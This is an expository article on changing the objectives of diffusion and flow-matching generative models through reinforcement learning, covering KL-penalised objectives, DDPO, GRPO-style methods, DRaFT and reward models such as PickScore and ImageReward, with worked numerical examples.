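# Setting New Objectives for Generative Models by Changing the Reward in Reinforcement Learning

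## What a reward changes in a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new samples, such as images, text or molecules, that resemble its training data. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to increase that reward. Developers can use it to give a working generative model a new objective by writing a rule that scores each output and training the model further to raise the score. This kind of training was applied first to language models and then to image generators. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the current era in the development of diffusion models, the family to which many image generators belong.

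### What a base model learns

The process starts from a base model, which is the pretrained model before anyone changes its objective. In *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) define this model's task as mimicry, or producing samples that could have come from the unknown distribution that produced the training data. Training therefore adjusts the network to make the real examples probable. The probability a model gives to the data is called its likelihood, and most pretraining maximises this or something close to it.

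Users mostly care about things other than likelihood. Someone who types a prompt wants a picture that looks good and shows the right thing, and a chemist wants a molecule that works as a drug. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) start from this mismatch in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They also point out that when researchers changed diffusion training to follow likelihood more strictly, the images often got worse. A model with perfect likelihood would reproduce its training data in the original proportions, including blurry snapshots and wrong captions. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) likewise says that the training loss of diffusion models in general has trouble capturing aesthetic preference or whether an image matches the meaning of its prompt.

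A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each training step mixes random noise into a real image at a randomly chosen strength, ranging from so little that the picture hardly changes to so much that only noise remains. The network receives the mixture and the strength, and predicts the noise that was added. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The usual justification for this loss is that lowering it raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

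To generate an image, the sampler works in reverse, starting from pure noise and repeatedly using the network to take a small step towards a cleaner image, then adding a little fresh randomness. Black and colleagues used 50 steps. Formally, each step draws the next image from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose variance follows a fixed schedule. A text-to-image model, trained on captioned images, also receives the prompt at every step. For each prompt c, the trained model defines a distribution p(x|c) over images x. Flow-matching models are similar, but their network learns a velocity that carries noise to data along a continuous path.

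### The two objectives

A reward function r(x, c) gives a number to an output x for a prompt c. It can be a calculation on the image file or the output of another neural network, and it doesn't have to contain any hint about how to improve the image. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model. In the ordinary version, developers collect new examples and carry on with the old loss. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, contrast this with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which makes the reward itself the objective:

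maximise E[r(x, c)]

Here E is the average over the prompts the designer chose and the images the model generates for them. A policy-gradient algorithm increases the average reward by making high-scoring samples more probable.

This objective doesn't refer to the training data, and the base model only determines where the search starts. This matters more because the reward is usually a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the "nominal" reward used in training from the "genuine" one. For example, the nominal reward might be a program that predicts aesthetic ratings, while the genuine reward is the taste of the people who gave the ratings. Developers fit such a predictor to a finite set of rated examples, which typically resemble the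 base model's training data. The predictor is accurate near those examples, but its accuracy far from them is untested, and an unconstrained optimiser will tend to find outputs that the predictor overrates.

The standard remedy charges the model for moving away from the base model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = E[log p(x) − log p_base(x)], averaging over samples x from p

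It measures how much more probable the new model makes its own samples than the base model did. If the two agree everywhere it is zero. It is also asymmetric, and as Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, sets out, it is infinite when p gives weight to something that p_base rules out altogether. With this KL penalty the objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

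where β is a positive number that the designer picks. Unlike the first objective, this one has an exact solution that fits on a line. For each prompt, the best possible distribution is

p∗(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The first factor favors plausible images by giving almost no weight to those the base model would almost never make, and the second favors images the designer wants. β sets the trade-off between them. An image ten times less likely than another under the base model needs about 2.3β more reward (β times the natural logarithm of ten) to be generated as often.

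Suppose a base model, given the prompt "wolf", produces photographs 90% of the time, paintings 9% and woodcuts 1%, and the reward is 5 for a photograph, 6 for a painting and 7 for a woodcut.

| | Photographs | Paintings | Woodcuts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.11 |
| β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 5.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 5.83 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 6.81 |

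At low β, the model produces mostly woodcuts because they happen to score higher under the reward, although the designer never asked for them. The average reward does not show how narrow the output has become.

The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(x) = β[log p∗(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective makes the terms in p_base cancel, which leaves

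β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p∗)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals p∗, so p∗ is the unique maximizer. Physicists have long known this expression for p∗ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered it independently.

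The formula also shows that a tiny penalty has a different effect from no penalty. As β shrinks towards zero, p∗ concentrates on the highest-scoring sample among those that the base model can produce. When β is exactly zero, the optimum is the highest-scoring sample of any kind, whether or not it looks natural. Uehara and colleagues make this their main argument for the penalty. The difference is somewhat less sharp in a real image model, because a sampler that adds Gaussian noise gives almost any image at least a minute probability. If β is small enough, a large error in the reward can outweigh that low probability.

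Still, their experiment on short DNA sequences is consistent with the argument. The reward was a learned estimate of how strongly a sequence binds to a human transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off). The researchers also had the true binding values, which they withheld from training. With no penalty, the learned reward reached 1.0 but the true one only 0.76, and the model produced the same sequence over and over. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered the learned reward slightly, to 0.987, and raised the true one to 0.84. Their method, which also uses a penalty, raised the true reward to 0.88. The sequences are only eight letters long, so the gaps may not be the same size for images.

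For diffusion models, the penalty in practice compares the new model with the base model at each denoising step and adds up the differences. Training normally leaves the distribution of the starting noise unchanged, and in that case the result is not p∗. The reweighting then happens only among the images reachable from a given starting point, so a starting point that leads mostly to poor images still produces the same share of the output. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) identifies this bias and removes it with a particular noise schedule during fine-tuning, while Uehara and colleagues also train the distribution of starting noise. So p∗ is best treated as the penalty's target, which a training run may miss because of this bias or because it stops early.

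### Prompts, datasets and guidance

Prompting a model is easier than training it with a reward, and it often works. But a prompt can control a property only to the extent that captions in the training data connected words with that property. Black and colleagues give the example of file size. People rarely caption a photograph with its size in kilobytes, so a model trained on captions can't learn what a request for a 20-kilobyte image of a wolf means. Adding "plain background" to the prompt might produce smaller files, but the user would be guessing about what compresses well.

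A reward based on file size takes a few lines of code. Black and colleagues saved each generated image as a JPEG and used the number of bytes as its score. They fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels so that the size depended only on how well the image compresses. Their base model was Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available text-to-image model, and the prompts named 398 kinds of animal. They trained one model to produce small files and another to produce large ones, changing only the sign of the score. The small-file model removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals, although the reward measured only file size.

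A developer could instead fix the captions by computing the size of every training image and adding it to the text. The tutorial by Uehara and colleagues considers this approach, in which a model learns to generate images for a given reward value and the user then requests a high one. It can work within the range that the data covers. But designers tend to want extreme values, which are rare or absent in the data, so the model has little to learn from in that range.

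A curated dataset has a related weakness. The developer collects examples that have the desired property and continues ordinary training on them, which is sensible when good examples exist and someone can pay to collect them. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that carefully designed datasets are typically expensive. The developer can instead use rejection sampling, which means generating many images with the model and keeping the best as examples. This depends on the base model producing good images at a reasonable rate. If one image in a thousand qualifies, then at the four seconds per image that Black and colleagues report, each usable image takes over an hour to produce. Their base model had a success rate of zero for "a dolphin riding a bike", so filtering could not have helped. They add that reinforcement learning on that prompt alone would not have helped either, because every attempt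 would have failed and given the model no training signal. Results for the prompt improved because the model was learning from easier prompts at the same time.

Retraining a model on its own samples, with more weight on those that scored well, is partway between training on a dataset and optimizing a reward. Black and colleagues compared several rounds of this retraining with their policy-gradient method on three goals, which were increasing image file size, decreasing it, and improving aesthetic quality. The policy-gradient method reached higher rewards on all three for the same number of scored images.

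Guidance is the closest alternative to fine-tuning because it also uses a score, but it leaves the model unchanged and steers each image during sampling. At every denoising step, the sampler computes which small change to the noisy image would raise the score and shifts the image in that direction. The original form needed a scorer that could handle noisy images. A later form, universal guidance, applies an ordinary scorer to the clean image that the diffusion model predicts at each step.

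In 2023, Black and colleagues compared universal guidance with their own fine-tuning method. Both used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings to estimate how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. The base model averaged 5.95, universal guidance 6.14, and the fine-tuned model 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. The standard errors were 0.05 or less, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the test covered only one prompt, "wolf", with 50 images per method, and universal guidance used settings recommended for style transfer, which may not suit aesthetic scores. Both methods were also optimizing the predictor's score, so the test doesn't show whether people would have preferred the images.

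The reason for using a single prompt was computing time. A guided image took almost two minutes on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, compared with four seconds for an ordinary one. Fine-tuning does its extra computation before the model is used. At those speeds, generating 20,000 training images takes about 22 hours, the same as the extra time guidance would need for roughly 700 images, and the training updates take further time. For a handful of images, guidance could still be faster overall, even at its 2023 speed.

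In a second comparison, Uehara and colleagues tested guidance against reinforcement learning in their DNA experiment. Guidance raised the learned reward from 0.45 to 0.81, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raised it to 0.98. Guidance also ended much further from the base model (a divergence of 709, against 110 for reinforcement learning with the penalty), though its sequences were slightly more varied. In the comparison against true binding, guidance scored 0.76, no better than training without a penalty.

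*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on steering during sampling, argues for steering over fine-tuning. It says that both approaches ideally aim at the same optimum, but fine-tuning has to redirect a whole model while steering deals with one sample at a time. It also reports that policy gradients were hard to get working on the complicated rewards of molecular design. Universal guidance, an earlier steering method, needs a gradient that indicates which small change would raise the reward, and a JPEG byte count doesn't provide one. Newer methods, several of which *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) reviews, can work on several half-finished images at once, estimate how each will score, and continue with the promising ones. They need only the value of the reward, so they can also steer by file size.

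The 2023 result is therefore better evidence about one early form of guidance than about steering in general. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) compares fine-tuning and guidance mainly by the computation they need. Fine-tuning takes a lot in advance but adds none per image, while guidance needs no training and works with an off-the-shelf reward model. On that view, fine-tuning is better for generating many images with a fixed objective, and steering is better when the objective changes from one request to the next.

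## How training uses the reward, and why only the reward has to be replaced

Policy-gradient training makes samples with high rewards more probable, which requires computing how probable each sample was under the model. This is impractical for a diffusion model because countless denoising paths can end in the same image, and the image's probability is the sum over all of them. Black and colleagues instead used the probability of each denoising step, which a short formula gives exactly. They called their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), and the main later methods for flow-matching models apply the same idea.

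### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each moment the system is in some state and takes an action, which leads to the next state and may bring a reward. The rule for choosing actions is the policy. Black and colleagues map image generation onto this as follows, with θ standing for the network's weights:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy image x_t.
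- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}.
- The policy is p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c), the normal distribution from which the sampler draws that next image.
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step, when the image is finished, and zero after every other step.

The sampler stays the same. Only the finished image receives a reward, so the total reward along a path is r(x_0, c), and maximising it is the same as maximising the average reward E[r(x, c)].

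What the mapping buys is a usable probability. With μ_θ for the mean of a step's normal distribution and σ_t² for its variance, the log-probability of the step is

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

The program can compute this number, and its derivative with respect to the weights, for every step it has recorded.

### From a score to an update

The gradient of the average reward follows from an identity from calculus, ∇p = p · ∇log p. Applied to a whole denoising path, it gives ∇E[r] = E[r · ∇log p_θ(path)]. The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. This leaves the basic DDPO formula:

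∇E[r] = E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Training differentiates log p but not the reward r. The reward is just a number that multiplies the gradient of log p, so it can come from any function, or even from a person typing in scores.

Suppose the network's mean for one value in a noisy image is 0.50 and the random draw lands on 0.53. If the finished image earns a positive score, training moves the mean for that situation slightly towards 0.53. A negative score moves it towards 0.47. Most of the random draws have nothing to do with the score, but over many images they move the mean in both directions about equally, so what remains is the effect of the draws that influenced the reward. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, estimate that close to half of the individual updates may work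 against the reward. This is a large part of why policy gradients need so many images.

A round of DDPO began with 256 images, each with its 50 recorded steps. The basic formula allows only one update per round, because it assumes that the images came from the current weights, and after the update they no longer do. Generating images is expensive, so Black and colleagues also tried a version that splits the round into four batches and makes four updates. It corrects for the mismatch by multiplying each step's contribution by an importance weight:

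ρ_t = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

Here p_old is the model that generated the images. A step that the current model would take twice as readily as the old one counts double. The correction becomes unreliable once the two models have moved far apart, so DDPO borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each step it maximises

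min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the normalised reward and the clip function cuts ρ_t off at the two limits. Once a step from a good image has become more probable by the fraction ε, raising it further gains nothing and the step stops contributing. The same holds for a step from a bad image that has become less probable by that fraction. Black and colleagues needed a very small ε of 0.0001. If all 50 steps of a path reached that limit, the whole path would be only about 0.5% more probable than before the round. The version with four updates did slightly better than the one with a single update, probably, they say, because it took more optimisation steps.

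*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) developed nearly the same method at the same time and included the step-by-step KL penalty. The KL divergence between the new and base models' distributions of finished images can't be computed, for the same reason that an image's probability can't. But the paper proves that the sum of the KL divergences at each step is at least as large, so penalising that sum also limits the divergence between the finished images.

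### Four images under two rewards

Raw scores work poorly as multipliers. Aesthetic scores, for example, are all positive, so the formula would reinforce every image, and ugly images only somewhat less than good ones. Subtracting the average score fixes this without changing the gradient on average, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own samples. Black and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, and keep a separate running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. Otherwise, a poor picture of an animal whose pictures always score well could be reinforced more than a good picture of an animal whose pictures don't.

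Suppose a model generates four portraits from one prompt, and training normalises their scores using the mean and standard deviation of the four. The aesthetic scores have a mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 0.447. For the same portraits, the scores from a program that estimates age from a face have a mean of 42 years and a standard deviation of 13.7 years.

| | Aesthetic score | Normalised | Estimated age | Normalised |
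|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5.2 | −1.34 | 61 | +1.39 |
| Image 2 | 5.6 | −0.45 | 34 | −0.58 |
| Image 3 | 6.0 | +0.45 | 48 | +0.44 |
| Image 4 | 6.4 | +1.34 | 25 | −1.24 |

Training with the aesthetic reward makes the steps that led to image 1 less probable, while training with the age reward makes them more probable by about as much. The effects are reversed for image 4, and images 2 and 3 are affected almost the same way by both rewards. The same code samples the images, records the steps and computes the gradients in both cases, and only the reward values differ. A designer who wants younger faces negates the age. Measuring age in months would not change the training, because the normalisation removes the unit.

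Normalising can also exaggerate trivial differences. If the four aesthetic scores were 5.79, 5.80, 5.80 and 5.81, they would normalise to −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a difference that no viewer could see would affect the model as strongly as the real differences in the table. If all four scores were equal, there would be no difference to train on.

### Group-relative methods for flow models

By 2025 many leading image generators were flow-matching models, and DDPO can't be applied to them directly. Their samplers are deterministic, so a given starting noise always leads to the same image. Without random draws at each step, there are no alternative steps to compare, and the step probabilities that DDPO uses take a lot of computation.

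Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by putting randomness back into the sampler. In a flow model, time t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (a finished image), and the network predicts a velocity v. The altered sampler computes each step as

x_{t+Δt} = x_t + [ v + (σ_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t)v) ] · Δt + σ_t · √|Δt| · ε

where Δt is negative and ε is fresh random noise (unrelated to the clipping limit above). Without the terms in σ_t this is the ordinary deterministic step. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise still in the image, so the new term removes a little extra old noise to make room for the new. In theory, with small enough steps, the correction leaves the overall distribution of images at every noise level as it was. The sampler wanders more but doesn't produce different kinds of pictures. Each step is now a draw from a normal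 distribution, and the rest of DDPO applies.

The amount of added noise affects how well training works. Liu and colleagues control it with a number a. In their text-rendering task, a = 0.1 gave slow progress and 0.7 worked best. Still more noise spoiled the images until they all scored zero and training failed. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found in *DanceGRPO* that too little noise hurt performance and that too much sometimes left visible noise in the images after training. A later method, *Neighbor GRPO* (2025), avoids the conversion to a random sampler.

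The "GRPO" in these names stands for group relative policy optimization, a method from language-model training. For each prompt the model generates a group of images, and the advantage of image i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The four-image table shows this calculation. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that network would need. GRPO differs less from DDPO, which has no such network either. But DDPO's running averages work best when the same prompts recur, while a group supplies its own average even for a prompt that appears only once. Xue and colleagues always trained on more than 10,000 prompts, and they describe DDPO as unstable beyond small sets of, for example, fewer than 100, although Black and colleagues used it successfully with 398 animal names.

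Both 2025 methods also reduce the computation needed for each round of training. Liu and colleagues generated their training images in 10 steps instead of the 40 used for finished pictures. The images were worse, but their ranking within a group was evidently still informative, because training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Using only 5 steps brought no consistent gain. Xue and colleagues kept the full number of steps but trained on a random 60% of them. They also started all images in a group from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to instability and reward hacking when they trained video models.

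*DanceGRPO* is the broadest test of whether the reward can be swapped. Xue and colleagues ran one algorithm on four base models, covering text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation. They used five kinds of reward. Four scored image aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, video aesthetics and motion quality. The fifth was a pass-or-fail score, which replaced the output of a model that predicts human preferences with 1 if it was above 0.28 and 0 otherwise. They didn't try every reward on every model, but training still raised the pass-or-fail score, which is good evidence that the algorithm needs only a number from the reward. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), researchers have since applied the approach to other fields, including speech enhancement and 3D generation. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) uses the same random sampler for text-to-speech, with several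 rewards at once, and confines the randomness to a few early steps.

All these methods use one number per image, so every step of a path gets the same advantage, whether it helped or not. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, give the example of a prompt for a red apple to the left of a green backpack. If the layout goes wrong halfway through, a low final score penalises all the steps equally, including those that drew a good apple. They add a second network, a critic, which learns to predict the final reward from a half-finished image. The critic learns from the same reward, so a designer can still swap the reward, but must also retrain the critic and keep it stable.

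### Retraining on weighted samples, and backpropagating through the reward

Reward-weighted regression uses the score without policy gradients, by repeatedly retraining a model on its own samples. Black and colleagues compared it with DDPO. It keeps the ordinary denoising loss but weights each image in proportion to exp(τ · r), where r is the image's reward and τ is a positive constant. A simpler variant keeps only the best-scoring images.

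The weights have a neat interpretation. Fan, Cheng and colleagues state that if each round of training succeeded perfectly, it would multiply the model's distribution by the weights. After n rounds the result would be

p_n(x) ∝ p_base(x) · exp(nτ · r(x))

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/(nτ). Each extra round would have the same effect as weakening the penalty, so the number of rounds would determine how far the model moves from its base.

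Real training falls short of this because the denoising loss only bounds an image's log-probability. Black and colleagues say this is why weighted retraining optimises the reward "only very approximately", and it fits the lower rewards they measured. Outdated data could also have explained those rewards. Weighted retraining generated 10,000 images per round against 256 for DDPO, so much of its data came from an earlier version of the model. Black and colleagues tested this explanation by shortening the rounds. This helped up to a point, but shortening them further made the results worse, and weighted retraining never matched DDPO at any setting.

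Backpropagation through the reward uses more information than either method. Many rewards are neural networks, so we can differentiate the score to find how each pixel should change to raise it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT). It computes the derivative of the score with respect to the finished image, then carries that derivative backwards through the denoising steps to the diffusion model's weights. DRaFT therefore doesn't have to discover by trial and error which random changes help, as a policy gradient does.

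Fan, Watkins and colleagues had considered this approach but rejected it because they expected it to need too much memory and become numerically unstable over many steps. Clark and colleagues reduced the memory by training a small set of added weights and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Gradients could still explode when they went back through all 50 steps, so they went back through only the final ones. Going back through the last step alone used computation most efficiently. A refinement of this one-step version adds noise to the finished image, denoises it again, and sums the gradients from several such repeats. With two repeats, it was about twice as efficient as the plain one-step version and used roughly 10% more computation.

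Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the LAION aesthetic score. They note that the first published DDPO results came from a faulty implementation, so they used corrected results from Black and colleagues, in which DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The bug therefore doesn't explain the gap. However, the comparison used a single smooth reward and 45 animal names as prompts, which are easy conditions for a gradient-based method.

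Like universal guidance, DRaFT needs a differentiable reward, which excludes byte counts, pass-or-fail checks and human verdicts. Clark and colleagues argue that many rewards are differentiable or have a differentiable approximation, and they applied DRaFT to image compressibility. But when a reward needs an approximation, changing the objective can involve writing a new one and checking that it tracks the real quantity, which is more work than replacing a function that returns a number.

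Having the gradient may also help less than the factor of 200 suggests. McAllister and colleagues built a method that needs only reward values and estimates a direction from pairs of similar images. When they replaced this estimate with the true gradient of the reward, the peak score on a benchmark of prompt agreement was 83.7, compared with 84.3 for the estimate. Also backpropagating the gradient through the sampling steps lowered the score to 68.8. They used a newer base model and a combination of two rewards, so their results don't directly contradict those of Clark and colleagues. But the results suggest that a good part of DRaFT's advantage came from the noise in DDPO's updates.

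### What else usually has to change

For a policy-gradient method, only the reward has to be replaced in the algorithm, but other parts of the training run may also have to change. The prompts are the clearest example. Black and colleagues used 398 animals for file size, 45 common animals for aesthetic quality, and those 45 combined with three activities, such as washing dishes, for agreement with the prompt. Liu and colleagues wrote separate prompt sets for arranging objects and for rendering text, and used a reward model of human preferences for their third task. The 20,000 text-rendering prompts all described a sign with certain words on it, because a reward for correct spelling can't be measured on an image without text. The base model can also limit what can be optimised. In video made from a still image, the input already fixes the look and the content, and Xue and colleagues found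 that they could optimise only the motion.

Normalising removes the effect of a reward's scale when there is only one reward. If two raw scores are added, the one with the larger spread dominates. McAllister and colleagues combined PickScore, a model of human preferences whose values are in the low twenties, with a prompt-agreement score from 0 to 100, and they divided the second by ten before adding. Xue and colleagues normalise each reward separately and add the results. This avoids choosing a divisor, but it still means choosing to give a typical difference in one reward the same weight as a typical difference in the other.

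The effect of the KL weight β depends on the reward. When training normalises the reward and then subtracts β times the divergence, β is in units of the reward's standard deviation. An extra reward of 2.3β standard deviations then offsets a tenfold lower probability under the base model. With β = 0.1 and the standard deviations from the four-image example, that is 0.10 aesthetic points or 3.2 years of age. Whether these amounts are sensible has to be judged separately for each reward. They also shrink during training as a group's images become more alike and the standard deviation falls, so the same β restrains the model less in the reward's own units.

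Papers differ on whether to keep the penalty. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without it and leave it out by default. Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, and found that the effect of dropping the penalty depended on the task. Image quality fell when they trained for object arrangement or for text. When they trained with the human-preference reward, quality held up but the images converged on a single style.

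Someone also has to decide when to stop training. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and judged by eye which saved version of each model was the last before its images began to deteriorate. Stopping after a fixed number of images wouldn't have worked. In one comparison, they trained a single model on four prompts with one reward and tracked its score on a second reward. The second score began to drop within 25,000 scored images for "four wolves in the park", earlier than for the other three prompts.

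Some rewards are harder to train on than others. Using *Flow-GRPO* with the same code and base model, McAllister and colleagues raised PickScore easily but had trouble raising their prompt-agreement score. Xue and colleagues abandoned one video reward model because its scores were unstable, rejected another as inaccurate on individual qualities, and dropped the prompt-agreement part of the one they kept. Each change presumably took them one line of code, but they needed several attempts to find a reward that worked.

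The firmest limit is that training can only reinforce what the model already sometimes produces. Suppose one image in a thousand has the desired property, the reward is pass or fail, and the groups contain 16 images. Then only about one group in 63 includes a success. In the other 62, every image gets the same reward, so normalising leaves no training signal. If the model never succeeds, a pass-or-fail reward never gives a signal. A graded reward still can, because two failures can score differently. Black and colleagues used one for "a dolphin riding a bike", a prompt with a success rate of zero, scoring each image by how well a machine-written description of it matched the prompt. Such differences in score help only if the better-scoring failures are also closer to a dolphin on a bike.

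Designers can work around this by giving partial credit. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues used the reward 1 − |n − N|/N, where N is the number of objects requested and n is the number a detector finds. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with three earns 0.75 and an image with two earns 0.5, so the model can still learn from a group with no correct images. They also chose the mix of prompts according to the base model's accuracy. They used prompts about placing one object relative to another most often, because the model got these right only 24% of the time. They left out single-object prompts because the model already got 98% of them right, and it learns as little from a group of all successes as from a group of all failures.

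The other solution is transfer from easier prompts, which is how the model eventually learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike. This transfer seems to be common but incomplete. Black and colleagues found that training for aesthetic quality on 45 animals carried over very well to other animals, and less well to everyday objects such as toasters. Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts for two, three or four objects, then tested it on prompts for five or six. The base model got these right 13% of the time, and the trained model 48%.

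## Choosing a reward: calculations, reward models, questions and human judges

The algorithm accepts any number as a reward, so the designer's main decision is how to produce that number. A program can compute it from the image file or from what a detector finds in the image. A trained network can predict how people would rate the image, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) can answer a question about it, or a person can score it. Scores that capture more of human judgment generally take more work to build, and it is harder to say exactly what they reward.

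### Calculations on the image file

JPEG file size is one of the simplest rewards. The JPEG format cuts an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and drops the weakest patterns. A block of clear sky takes only a few numbers to describe, while a block of fur takes many. Rewarding small files therefore favors smooth images, and rewarding large files favors fine detail anywhere in the image.

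JPEG is bad at compressing sharp edges and high-frequency noise, meaning brightness that changes from one pixel to the next. This is why the model drew smooth animals and left out backgrounds when Black and colleagues rewarded small files. The model rewarded for large files filled its pictures with sharp edges and noise.

A calculation needs no ratings and no second network. It is also never wrong about what it measures, so any gap between nominal and genuine reward comes only from the designer's choice of what to calculate. Here the reward depends only on file size and ignores the subject of the picture, so a plain grey square scores higher than any picture of a wolf. Someone who asks for a small picture file of a wolf nearly always wants the wolf to remain visible. In these runs, it did so only because of the model's starting point and the decision to stop training in time.

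### From ratings and choices to a score

The LAION aesthetics predictor is a very small reward model built on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. The predictor multiplies each number in the image's vector by a fixed weight, fitted to human ratings, and adds up the results. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks. When Black and colleagues trained a model on this score, its output changed from naturalistic animals to artistic drawings, which is a success if the designer shares the raters' taste.

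This calculation does not use the prompt, so an attractive image of a wolf gets the same score whether the user asked for a wolf or a toaster.

Preference models take the prompt into account, and they learn from choices between images instead of ratings of single images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application to collect such choices. A user typed a prompt, saw two generated images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The researchers trained their reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 of these judgments from 4,375 users.

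To turn choices into a score, they assume that each image has a score s and that the scores determine how likely a user is to prefer image A to image B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The predicted probability P that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for an option that leads by one point, and 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable, by minimising −log P for each choice.

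Suppose the network currently gives image A a score of 0.3 and image B a score of 0.8, and the user picks A. The formula gives that choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97, and its gradient pushes A's score up and B's down with a strength of 0.62. If the user had picked B, the more likely choice, the strength would have been only 0.38. If the user declares a tie, the target is 50% each, so training pulls the two scores together. After many thousands of corrections, the network gives high scores to the sort of image that usually wins, including images that nobody has compared.

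Adding ten points to the score of every image for one prompt would leave all the probabilities for that prompt unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether a good image of a wolf should score higher than a good image of a toaster. This does little harm in the training methods described earlier, because they compare each image with others for the same prompt.

PickScore computes s from the same kind of vectors that the aesthetics predictor uses. It multiplies the image's vector by the prompt's vector, number by number, adds up the products and scales the total. The prompt's vector takes the place of the predictor's fixed weights. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned an existing CLIP model in less than an hour on eight A100 processors, so nearly all the effort went into gathering the choices.

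In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead paid annotators from a professional company to rank between four and nine images per prompt. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. In two months, the annotators produced 136,892 compared pairs for 8,878 prompts. The survey of reward models in *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes a third model, the Human Preference Score (HPS), which was also built from a large collection of human choices among generated images.

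Kirstain and colleagues tested how well several of these models predict users' choices, using 500 choices from their own application. They gave a prediction half a point when either it or the user's choice, but not both, was a tie, which is why random guessing scores above 50%.

| Scorer | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic choices |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
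| CLIP without preference training | 60.8% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 56.8% |
| Random guessing | 56.8% |

I would not take the researchers' claim that PickScore's performance is superhuman at face value. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the original user had in mind. PickScore's 2.5-point lead over them is also not much larger than the sampling error, which is about two points with 500 test choices. PickScore had an advantage over the other models too, because only it was trained on choices from the same application. The more informative result is that the aesthetics predictor did no better than guessing on this test.

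The reward models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In tests by Xu and colleagues, two annotators preferred the same image 65.3% of the time, and ImageReward agreed with an annotator equally often. A score with this many errors can still work for training because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of images, but a consistent preference, such as one for strong colours, adds up.

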